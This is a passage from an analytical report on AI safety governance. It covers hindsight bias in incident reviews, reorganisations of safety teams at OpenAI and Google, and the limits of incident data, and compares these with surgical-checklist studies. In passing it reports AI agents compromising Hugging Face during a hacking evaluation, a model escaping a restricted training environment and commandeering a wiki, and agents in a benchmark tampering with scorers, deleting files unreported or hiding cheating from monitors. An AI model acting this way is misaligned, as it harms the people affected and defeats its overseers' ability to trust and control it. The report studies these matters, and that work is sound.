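Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. A reader who knows about the attack on Hugging Face will find the alert of 27 June ominous, but the person on call that day saw hacking during a hacking test, where it was expected.

OpenAI's technical report states that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The announcement OpenAI published the same day says "should have" instead. This small change in wording turns a claim about what was possible into a criticism of the people who decided.

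To judge the decision fairly, an investigator would need to know about the other alerts. Suppose OpenAI's responders receive 200 alerts like this one, stopping an evaluation costs $50,000, and one of the 200 alerts comes before a break-in that costs $20 million. A responder who always lets the evaluation continue will be right 199 times out of 200. But stopping every time would cost $10 million, half as much as the break-in, so the company should still tell its responders to stop. If only one alert in 1,000 came before a break-in, stopping every time would cost $50 million for each break-in avoided, and the responder's advice to continue would be correct.

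These numbers are invented, and the real ones aren't public, but they show that a responder can judge a single alert sensibly under a bad policy. Blaming that person would change little, whereas a new default, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing work, applies to every later alert.

The same caution applies to the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off. OpenAI had released several major updates to the model in the previous year. The decision to launch looks more reasonable if testers had expressed similar unease about each of those updates and the updates had turned out fine, and worse if testers had never complained before.

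A search box is a form, so a model banned from submitting forms would be unable to do much on many websites. Such a ban seems obvious now, after the police tip, but the designers at Anthropic had to guess in advance which of many possible actions would matter. Their list covered passwords, purchases and personal data.

Even allowing for hindsight bias, people could have recognized some of these problems at the time. By 5 July OpenAI's responders knew that an internal service had been seriously compromised during a hacking evaluation. They could see from that alone that a longer pause might be wise, without knowing about Hugging Face. Recognizing the problem with Meta's passage about children required no foresight.

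An investigator can reduce the bias by relying on messages and notes from the time instead of later interviews. The investigator could also show experienced responders from other companies a set of old alerts, including the one from June, and ask which evaluations they would stop, without telling them what followed. If most of them would let the June evaluation continue, the fault would lie mainly in the information or the rules that OpenAI gave its staff.

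### Why prevented incidents seldom become public

All four cases are known because something went wrong. When a warning works, there is usually no victim to complain and no journalist to ask questions. The company may not want to describe a weakness it has just repaired or a feature it decided not to sell, and the employee who raised the concern may be unable to discuss it.

Legal reporting duties do little to fill the gap, since they mostly apply to incidents that have already occurred and that the company has noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that every such duty begins when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive.

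OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that one of its models had taken over a German wiki to use as a message board, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The company has since started work on a framework for deciding when to disclose such behaviour.

Outside investigators face these incentives too. METR admitted that, while writing about the Hugging Face attack, it was aware that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. The public might have learned more about this incident from a harsher report, but been less likely to hear about the next one.

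As a result, we cannot tell from the known cases how often escalation works. Suppose that safety staff at one developer object to 20 launches in a year. The company quietly fixes 18 of the products and releases the other two unchanged, and one of those causes a scandal. At a second developer, staff object to two launches, the company releases both products unchanged, and one causes a scandal. Newspapers would report one scandal at each company, even though the first acted on 90% of the objections and the second on none. Either company could correct this impression by publishing how many launches its reviewers had asked it to delay or change, and how often it had agreed, without describing the products.

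## What happened when safety teams were moved or dissolved

AI developers have reorganised their safety staff many times since 2022, but hardly any of these changes allow a fair comparison of a company's incidents before and after. Such a comparison would avoid one problem with comparing different companies, whose products and users may have little in common.

### Earlier closures

Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in a reorganisation in October 2022, then laid off the rest in March 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules. In February 2023, the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine insulted and threatened some users. The October cut could have contributed to this, but the March layoffs came too late to be a cause.

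Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. Twenty-one months later, Reuters reported that Meta's chatbot standards permitted romantic roleplay with children. It is unclear whether the breakup contributed, because nobody has shown that the team would have reviewed the standards, and Meta still had a chief ethicist, who approved them.

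At the end of 2023 OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment would work on aligning AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness would assess new models for danger.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. It moved the remaining researchers into its main research division, where they would be less isolated. Holmes saw some merit in this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. But integration does not help a company's safety work if the researchers leave, and Fortune (2024) named eight more people with a background in long-term safety research who had left by late August.

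OpenAI later closed two smaller groups and moved their members to other teams. The first, in October 2024, was its AGI readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. The second, in early 2026, was its seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist.

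### Safety joins research at OpenAI

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company before, took over temporarily and reported to Glaese.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained the change in a memo that Wired journalist Zeff saw. Chen wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so safety work had become harder to coordinate than ever. In a statement, he said safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. An earlier role would address a common complaint among the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, that they heard about products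 too late to change them.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. The earlier attempt evidently hadn't solved the coordination problem for good, although release cycles had shortened a lot since then.

In the week of the handover, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which OpenAI said showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Achiam told colleagues that week that he would leave too. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

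### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given its areas of work to senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told several news outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

The two accounts agree on many points. Different people now lead the work on different risks, which OpenAI lists as cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says the leaders of all three report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called the head of safety, without the word "interim". Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to lead the team, no longer leads it. O'Brien reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* that Scandinaro will now work on the implications of self-improving AI. Nobody seems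 to have lost their job.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team. Two news outlets received the same denial from the company. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that Scandinaro's change of role was the only change to the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added the denial but kept the original article, because no one disputed the division of subjects and the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

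OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether the three leaders run one team or belong to three, since they could have the same boss in either case. It would help to know whether their staff share a budget and a plan, and who besides Jain compares their results.

That comparison matters because dangerous abilities can combine. Suppose a new model falls slightly short of the High thresholds for hacking and self-improvement. Each leader could correctly report that the model was below the threshold, but with both abilities it might be able to break into a data centre and use the computers there to train a better version of itself. Under the old arrangement, the head of preparedness would have been the obvious person to notice, since the job covered threat models, capability tests and risk thresholds across all the subjects, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead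 as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, spotting such combinations falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety department.

On the other hand, OpenAI has named an owner for each risk, as supporters of clear accountability often recommend. A biology expert will probably judge a biological danger better than a generalist would. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

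The old arrangement had not been stable either. OpenAI reassigned its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024. Two other executives then oversaw the work, but one left the company and the other moved to recruiting, and by December 2025 the post had no permanent holder. Scandinaro then held it for about half a year. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted on 11 July that the company still had a head of preparedness, so Scandinaro's time in the post ended after the merger of safety and research.

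### Three dismissals in October

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety.

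Korbak was told the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

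The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. Neither side blamed the July reorganisation, but the dismissals could affect how well it works. Involving safety staff earlier in launch decisions helps only if they say what they think, and the researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the case had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Even if OpenAI is right about the breach, it has to convince the remaining staff that they won't be fired for honest objections.

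### Google's responsibility team

In late August 2026 Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the move, according to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google planned the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Both articles appeared before then, so they do not confirm that it happened.

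The unit tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, the kind of work that might have caught teenagers' dependence on the voice companion.

Staff told managers the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described a related fear that the unit would get worse at detecting threats. Some staff asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned down some of these requests. Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

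In 2022 Google moved RESIN, a group that reviewed projects against the company's AI principles, into the compliance unit of global affairs. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, the company described the move as more centralised governance, while some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users.

In April 2024, Google moved other teams in the opposite direction, announcing in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". That closeness is a good argument against the 2026 transfer. The balance may have changed as DeepMind grew, but Google's stated reason for that transfer, at least as Drecksler reports it, doesn't explain how the staff will make up for being further from the models.

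### Closer to research or closer to government relations

| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Google, planned for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who moves** | The safety teams | About 90 responsibility staff |
| **New position** | Under the vice president of research and safety | In global affairs, with lobbying and public policy |
| **Company's reason** | Earlier influence on models and launches | Closer links between responsibility teams |
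| **What staff could gain** | Early knowledge of new models and a say in training them | Distance from the people who build Gemini |
| **What they could lose** | A separate route to senior leaders | Sight of new models, and freedom from the company's political interests |

OpenAI's arrangement makes it easier to fix a problem while a model is still in training. If Jain's staff find that a model hides its mistakes, Glaese can assign researchers to retrain it without first persuading another department. Glaese also has a background in alignment, so the merger puts safety under someone with an interest in it.

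However, Glaese has to deliver research progress as well as safety, and may hear an objection before anyone more senior does. The response then depends largely on how Glaese, or a less sympathetic successor, weighs progress against safety. The Safety Advisory Group is a partial check because it reviews test results regardless of which part of the company the testers work in.

At Google, the heads of the Gemini teams would no longer manage the people who test Gemini for danger. Global affairs staff also know what governments are likely to require, and practitioners told Ahlawat and colleagues that legal arguments work best. A tester might get a faster response from Gemini's engineers if a colleague from global affairs joined the discussion.

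But global affairs has its own interests. If the voice companion's developer put its dependence researcher in a department like this, the researcher would not report to the head of product but would share a boss with the people preparing to tell a legislature that the product was safe. A finding that 5% of teenage users showed signs of dependence would be unwelcome in both departments.

The Google transfer looks riskier for the weapons testers than for the psychologists. Weapons testers need early access to new models and to researchers who can explain them. Working close to the product is less risky for them because their findings seldom threaten a feature that drives usage. Research on users' wellbeing can, so it makes sense to keep the psychologists further from the product, although a lobbying department seems an odd place to put them. Google could have treated the two groups differently.

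### The order of events

An incident that came before a reorganisation cannot be its effect. The table puts the main events of 2026 in order.

| Date in 2026 | Changes to safety staff | Incidents and releases |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to 7 July | | OpenAI staff see warning signs; hacking evaluations resume on 7 July after a short stop |
| 6–10 July | OpenAI merges safety with research; Heidecke announces his departure | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |
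| 11–13 July | | OpenAI's agents compromise Hugging Face |
| End of July | Disputed change to the Preparedness team | |
| Early September | Planned date of Google's transfer | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | | An OpenAI research model escapes a restricted training environment |
| 9 October | OpenAI confirms that it has fired three safety researchers | |

The change to the Preparedness team came at least two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't have caused the break-in. The break-in may have contributed to the change, since Brockman said the company's technical advances required stronger safeguards.

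The July merger's role is less clear. The first warning signs appeared weeks before Chen's memo, but OpenAI decided to restart the evaluations in the week of the merger. Managers about to get a new boss may have paid less attention to an outage. There is no public evidence of this, and poor communication between teams is enough to explain the decision.

Neither of two events at OpenAI in September is good evidence about the reorganisation, because each might have happened under the old structure. The model's escape on 20 September followed both changes, and a critic could blame them for it. The same month, OpenAI delayed a model because its researchers had raised security concerns. A supporter could cite that delay in the reorganisation's favour, since Chen had promised safety staff more influence over launches.

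### What else changed at the same time

OpenAI was replacing much of its senior leadership that summer. Within about a month it lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer, and its second-in-command, Fidji Simo, who stayed on as an adviser. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to concentrate on revenue. One person told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. A *Financial Times* source, quoted by CTech, described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about the company's focus.

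Over the same period, the company tightened its controls and its models became more dangerous, with Astra reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. The more capable models could explain a rise in incidents after July, and the new monitoring could explain a fall.

Google's planned transfer followed upheaval at DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes to DeepMind's teams on 5 August. Fortune (2026) reported that co-founder Demis Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman and that chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving. It linked the turmoil to stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described pressure on Google to move faster. If a later Gemini model caused harm, the rush to release it would be at least as plausible an explanation as the responsibility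 team's new position.

### Counting incidents before and after

Even incident counts can mislead. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports. Its entries include *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), so the reported closure of the Preparedness team is itself counted as an incident or hazard. Anyone using these entries to test whether the closure led to more incidents would be counting the closure as one of its own effects. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which also presents the disputed closure as fact.

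Even with accurate counts, serious incidents would be too rare to show quickly whether a reorganisation had increased them. Suppose a developer normally averages two a quarter, at random intervals, and a reorganisation doubles the rate to four. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, a developer whose rate had not changed would have six or more incidents in about 2% of quarters. A researcher who wanted to be reasonably sure that an increase was not due to chance might therefore wait for six. But a developer whose rate had doubled would have fewer than six in about 79% of quarters, and the researcher would miss the increase in each of them.

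With a full year of figures, the researcher would expect eight incidents at the old rate and 16 at the new one. With a cut-off of 14, the chance of detecting the increase would rise to about 73%, and the risk of a false alarm would be about 3%. But the company would have to go that year without reorganizing its safety teams again, and at OpenAI the July merger and the disputed change to the Preparedness team were about three weeks apart.

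## Whether companies with stronger arrangements have fewer incidents

One company's incident record is usually too short to show the effect of a reorganisation, so a researcher might instead compare many companies at the same time. The researcher would need to measure how each company organises its safety work and how often its products cause harm. Executive surveys cover how the work is organised and include a few questions about harm. Incident databases cover only harm, and independent tests measure how models behave, not what happens to users.

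### What executives report

*State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports the most relevant survey, which the consultancy McKinsey ran with the team behind the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. About 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. They worked in many industries, so most of their organisations probably use AI rather than develop it.

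About 8% of the organisations, or roughly 40, reported an AI incident, the same share as a year earlier. Stanford HAI describes their answers as showing an increase, because the share of these organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while McKinsey describes the frequency of incidents as stable. In a sample of 40, chance alone could move a figure of 50% by about 15 percentage points either way, so the survey isn't enough to tell which description is right.

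In the same survey, a quarter of respondents said responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% the year before. This is the closest any of these sources comes to linking governance with incidents, but it is based on respondents' opinions.

Part of the rise reflects more companies having policies, since the share without any fell from 24% to 11%. Among companies that had them, the share reporting fewer incidents still rose from about 22% to 28%. Oddly, 25% reported a reduction, though only 8% had any incidents in either year. Most of those respondents, some of whom had probably helped to write the policies, may have been remembering earlier years or guessing what would have happened without the policies.

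McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI, particularly a dedicated governance role or an audit and ethics team, averaged 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those with no accountable function. But governance is one of the five things the scale measures, so a company may score higher partly because it has named an owner.

McKinsey's article does not give separate incident rates for organisations with and without a function primarily responsible for AI governance, and the sample is too small for a useful comparison. About 5% of organisations, or 25, had no such function. At the average rate, two of them would have had an incident. One more or one fewer would change the group's rate from 8% to 12% or 4%.

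The question about ownership also covered only which function had *primary* responsibility, so the answers cannot be used to tell whether sharing the work helps. A company whose head of risk decides alone would give the same answer as one whose head of risk chairs a committee of eight functions.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a larger McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), has a different limitation. It collected answers from 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and compares 92 "high performers", who credit AI with significant value and at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit, with 1,429 others. The high performers were more likely to say that their organisations were working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. They were also more than three times as likely to be using AI agents at scale in most parts of the business. Wider use creates more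 opportunities for something to go wrong, so such a company could have more incidents than its competitors even if each use of AI were safer.

### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is an open collection whose human editors check whether AI was involved enough in each submitted incident to include it. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its records are fairly reliable, but the editors add cases slowly and favour prominent ones reported in English.

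The OECD's monitor, which automatically searches the news in several languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts have risen steeply, but the gap between them shows how much a total depends on how incidents are collected.

Incident counts based on news reports can't provide a rate per user or per product, because the reports rarely say how many people used a product or how many tasks it carried out. The AI Incident Database's annual total rose by 55% in 2025, but the risk per use could still have fallen if the use of AI grew by more than that. Developers could supply the missing figures, but they have become less open. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on what happens after release.

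The incidents also vary a lot in size and in who was responsible. One of Stanford HAI's examples is a wave of scams in which criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to get money from fans. This single example involves many victims. The account doesn't identify the AI tools behind the videos, so a researcher couldn't use it to judge any developer's safety team.

Harms that build up in private are less likely to make the news. The invented voice companion could leave thousands of teenagers sleeping badly without any of them appearing in either database. Researchers can find some of these harms in what users write online. According to Stanford HAI, Zhang and colleagues studied more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from a forum for users of Replika, a companion app, and identified six types of harm. Their study is good evidence that these harms occur, but it can't show how common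 the harms are because people who post on a forum may differ from other users.

A website that collects complaints about AI agents has the same problem, because a popular coding agent will attract more complaints than a worse one that hardly anybody uses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 incidents, mostly from sites popular with programmers, and labels them "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier rated about 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe.

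### How the safer company can look worse

Even a company's own records can mislead, because they contain only the incidents it noticed. Suppose two companies have the same number of users.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 80 | 40 |

If Company A has half as many incidents as Company B but records twice as many, a journalist who compared their records would wrongly praise Company B. An executive whose bonus depended on those records would have a reason to stop looking for incidents.

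The number of users can reverse the ranking again. If Company A had 10 million users and Company B had 50 million, A would have ten actual incidents per million users and B would have four. Company B would then be safer per user, although it has more incidents in total and misses most of them.

This bias probably makes cross-functional teams look worse than they are, since one of their purposes is to notice more incidents. In the invented example, the monitoring team halved the number of dependent teenagers but recorded five times as many cases.

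A researcher who knew each company's detection rate could estimate its true number of incidents by dividing its recorded incidents by that rate. Comparing two separate sources is one way to estimate the rate. Suppose Company B's monitoring finds 40 incidents, users complain about 50, and ten appear in both lists. Monitoring caught ten of the 50 incidents users complained about, or 20%, which suggests a true total of 40 ÷ 0.2, or 200.

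The calculation works only if the two sources are independent. They may not be, because obvious incidents are likely to reach both and subtle ones may reach neither. If 25 incidents appeared in both lists, it would give a detection rate of 50% and a total of only 80. The estimate could be far too low for a harm like dependence, which neither the classifiers nor the support agent recognised as a violation.

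### How often agents cheat in tests

Tests avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same tasks. Developers could publish comparable results, but Stanford HAI found that, of the leading models it examined, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two common safety and responsibility benchmarks. Companies test much more internally, but outsiders can't easily compare the results.

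On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched 17 public benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

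The table gives some of the results from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

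OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The way those companies work, including how they organise their safety staff, may well contribute. But company structure alone can't explain the results, because two of Google's models are 55 percentage points apart. Google's best model is only about seven points behind OpenAI's best.

Google may have reorganised between those two models, since it planned to move its responsibility team in September. A reorganisation is less likely to explain the difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan lists only six days apart. Some of that smaller gap could be chance, because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Structure could also affect models differently, for example if a company's safety staff spend most of their time on some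 models and very little on others.

The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. If the way a company organised its safety work made all its models safer in every respect, its rank should vary less between tests.

Gray Swan has links to the companies it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. In 2024, OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder, as chair of its board's safety committee. Nothing suggests that these links affected the scores, but Kolter's role is relevant when OpenAI's models rank first.

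Detection affects results even in a controlled test. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting figures as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases. A model that hid its cheating well could therefore score better than one that cheated openly.

Gray Swan's benchmark measures how agents behave in tests, not how many real incidents they cause. The score doesn't reflect how many people use a model or what they let it do. If agents behaved as they did in the test, one that cheats on 1% of tasks and carries out 10 million a day would cheat 100,000 times a day, while one that cheats on 60% and carries out 10,000 would cheat 6,000 times. The harm would also depend on the work, since cheating when managing a hospital's records could do more damage than cheating when sorting photographs.

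### Separating teamwork from everything else

None of these surveys, databases and tests separates the effect of cross-functional work from the effects of company size, budget, model capability and number of users, so they cannot establish whether sharing safety work across functions reduces incidents. Scores for published safety frameworks don't help much either, because they rate only the documents.

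Company size complicates the comparison because it affects both safety work and exposure to harm. In Stanford HAI's figures, 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with less than $1 billion expected to spend under $5 million. Larger organisations also use AI more. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported using agents at scale, compared with 22% from smaller ones.

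A simple comparison of companies could be misleading. Suppose cross-functional teams reduce incidents at companies of every size, but large companies are much more likely to have such teams.

| | With a team | Without a team |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 90 companies, 10 incidents each | 10 companies, 14 incidents each |
| Small companies | 10 companies, 1 incident each | 90 companies, 2 incidents each |
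| Average per company | 9.1 incidents | 3.2 incidents |

Companies with safety teams have nearly three times as many incidents on average, even though the teams reduce incidents at both large and small companies. A researcher could avoid wrongly concluding that the teams increase incidents by comparing large companies only with other large companies.

Capability is a similar confounder. A developer whose models are good at hacking has more ways to cause a serious incident and more reason to hire safety staff. Developers with more capable models might therefore have both larger safety teams and more incidents, and a researcher who didn't account for capability could wrongly conclude that safety teams cause incidents.

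Correcting for size, budget, capability and number of users all at once would take far more companies than exist at the frontier. Dividing companies into high and low on each factor would create 16 groups, and each group would need at least one company with a cross-functional team and one without, or at least 32 companies in total. The European Code was drafted on the expectation that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

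An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the other factors the same. Srinivasan and colleagues ran one, but only with teams of AI agents.

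## Evidence from surgery, spaceflight and software security

There are too few AI developers for the kind of comparison that surgery allows. Hospitals perform thousands of similar operations, several professions share the work, and everyone agrees on how to count deaths. Spaceflight has had far fewer accidents than surgery, but investigators have examined who held authority beforehand in more detail than anyone has for an AI incident. Software security is the closest to AI developers' work but has the least evidence on sharing responsibility.

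### One checklist, two results

A surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse may each know something about a patient that the others don't. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist to make them stop and talk before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results from eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, the death rate fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of publication.

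Hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical safety checklists between 2008 and 2010, and from July 2010 the health ministry required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

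| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals** | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| **Sample before and after** | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| **Deaths** | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| **Complications** | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| **Source of the data** | Collected for the study as patients were treated | Administrative health records |

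Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The best estimate was a 9% fall in the odds of death, and the data were consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. However, the sample was large enough to make a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals very unlikely.

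### Why the results may differ

The staff of the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching them, and people often work more carefully under observation. Ontario's hospitals, which were following a government policy, reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but a nurse can tick every box without the team discussing the items. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted these figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

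Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital whose results give this explanation some support. Its staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. But a team trying to save a dying patient is more likely to skip items, so patients with an incomplete checklist may have been sicker already. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the difference in deaths.

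Ontario's patients also had less to gain from the checklist, since about 61% had operations that didn't require a hospital stay and a fifth had eye surgery. But the checklist did no better in emergency operations, where the risk was higher. Deaths after those operations fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, proportionally about the same as the overall fall and also not statistically significant.

Both studies compared hospitals only with their own past. Surgical results tend to improve over time anyway, so this method usually makes a new checklist look more effective than it is. The large improvement in the eight hospitals is therefore less convincing, and the finding of only a small improvement in Ontario is harder to dismiss. Urbach and colleagues add that if thousands of hospitals adopt a checklist, some will improve by chance, and those are the most likely to publish their results.

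In a response published by Longwoods, critics of the Ontario study objected to its methods and worried that patients would suffer if hospitals lost faith in the checklist. Some of them had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, so they knew how hospitals used it but also had a stake in its success.

Later research hasn't fully settled the matter. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies from 2009 to 2021, of which five were before-and-after studies and eight followed groups of patients without assigning hospitals at random. It doesn't include a 2015 Norwegian trial that randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two hospitals began using the checklist. Complications fell significantly in that trial, but the overall fall in deaths was not significant.

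### Training the whole team

Unlike both checklist studies, *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) included a comparison group of hospitals that had not yet received team training. It covered 182,409 operations at 108 US veterans' hospitals between 2006 and 2008. By the end, 74 of the hospitals had received the training and 34 had not.

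After two months of preparation, each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks, a technique borrowed from airline crews, and to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Trainers then coached them by phone every quarter for a year.

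Deaths fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. Among hospitals with similar starting points, the decline was about 50% greater with training. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with a further fall of 0.5 deaths per 1,000 operations. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011) found in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* that complications also fell.

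Some of the extra improvement in the trained hospitals may have been a return to normal. They started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the other hospitals with 15, and both groups ended at 14. Hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad year whatever they do. Matching hospitals by their starting rates reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The hospitals also weren't assigned at random. Regional directors requested training dates partly based on how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital that is ready for training may be well run in other ways. The comparison group was measured only from 2006 to 2007, while 32 of the trained hospitals were measured from 2007 to 2008. If something else reduced deaths in 2008, the drop would have looked like an effect of the training.

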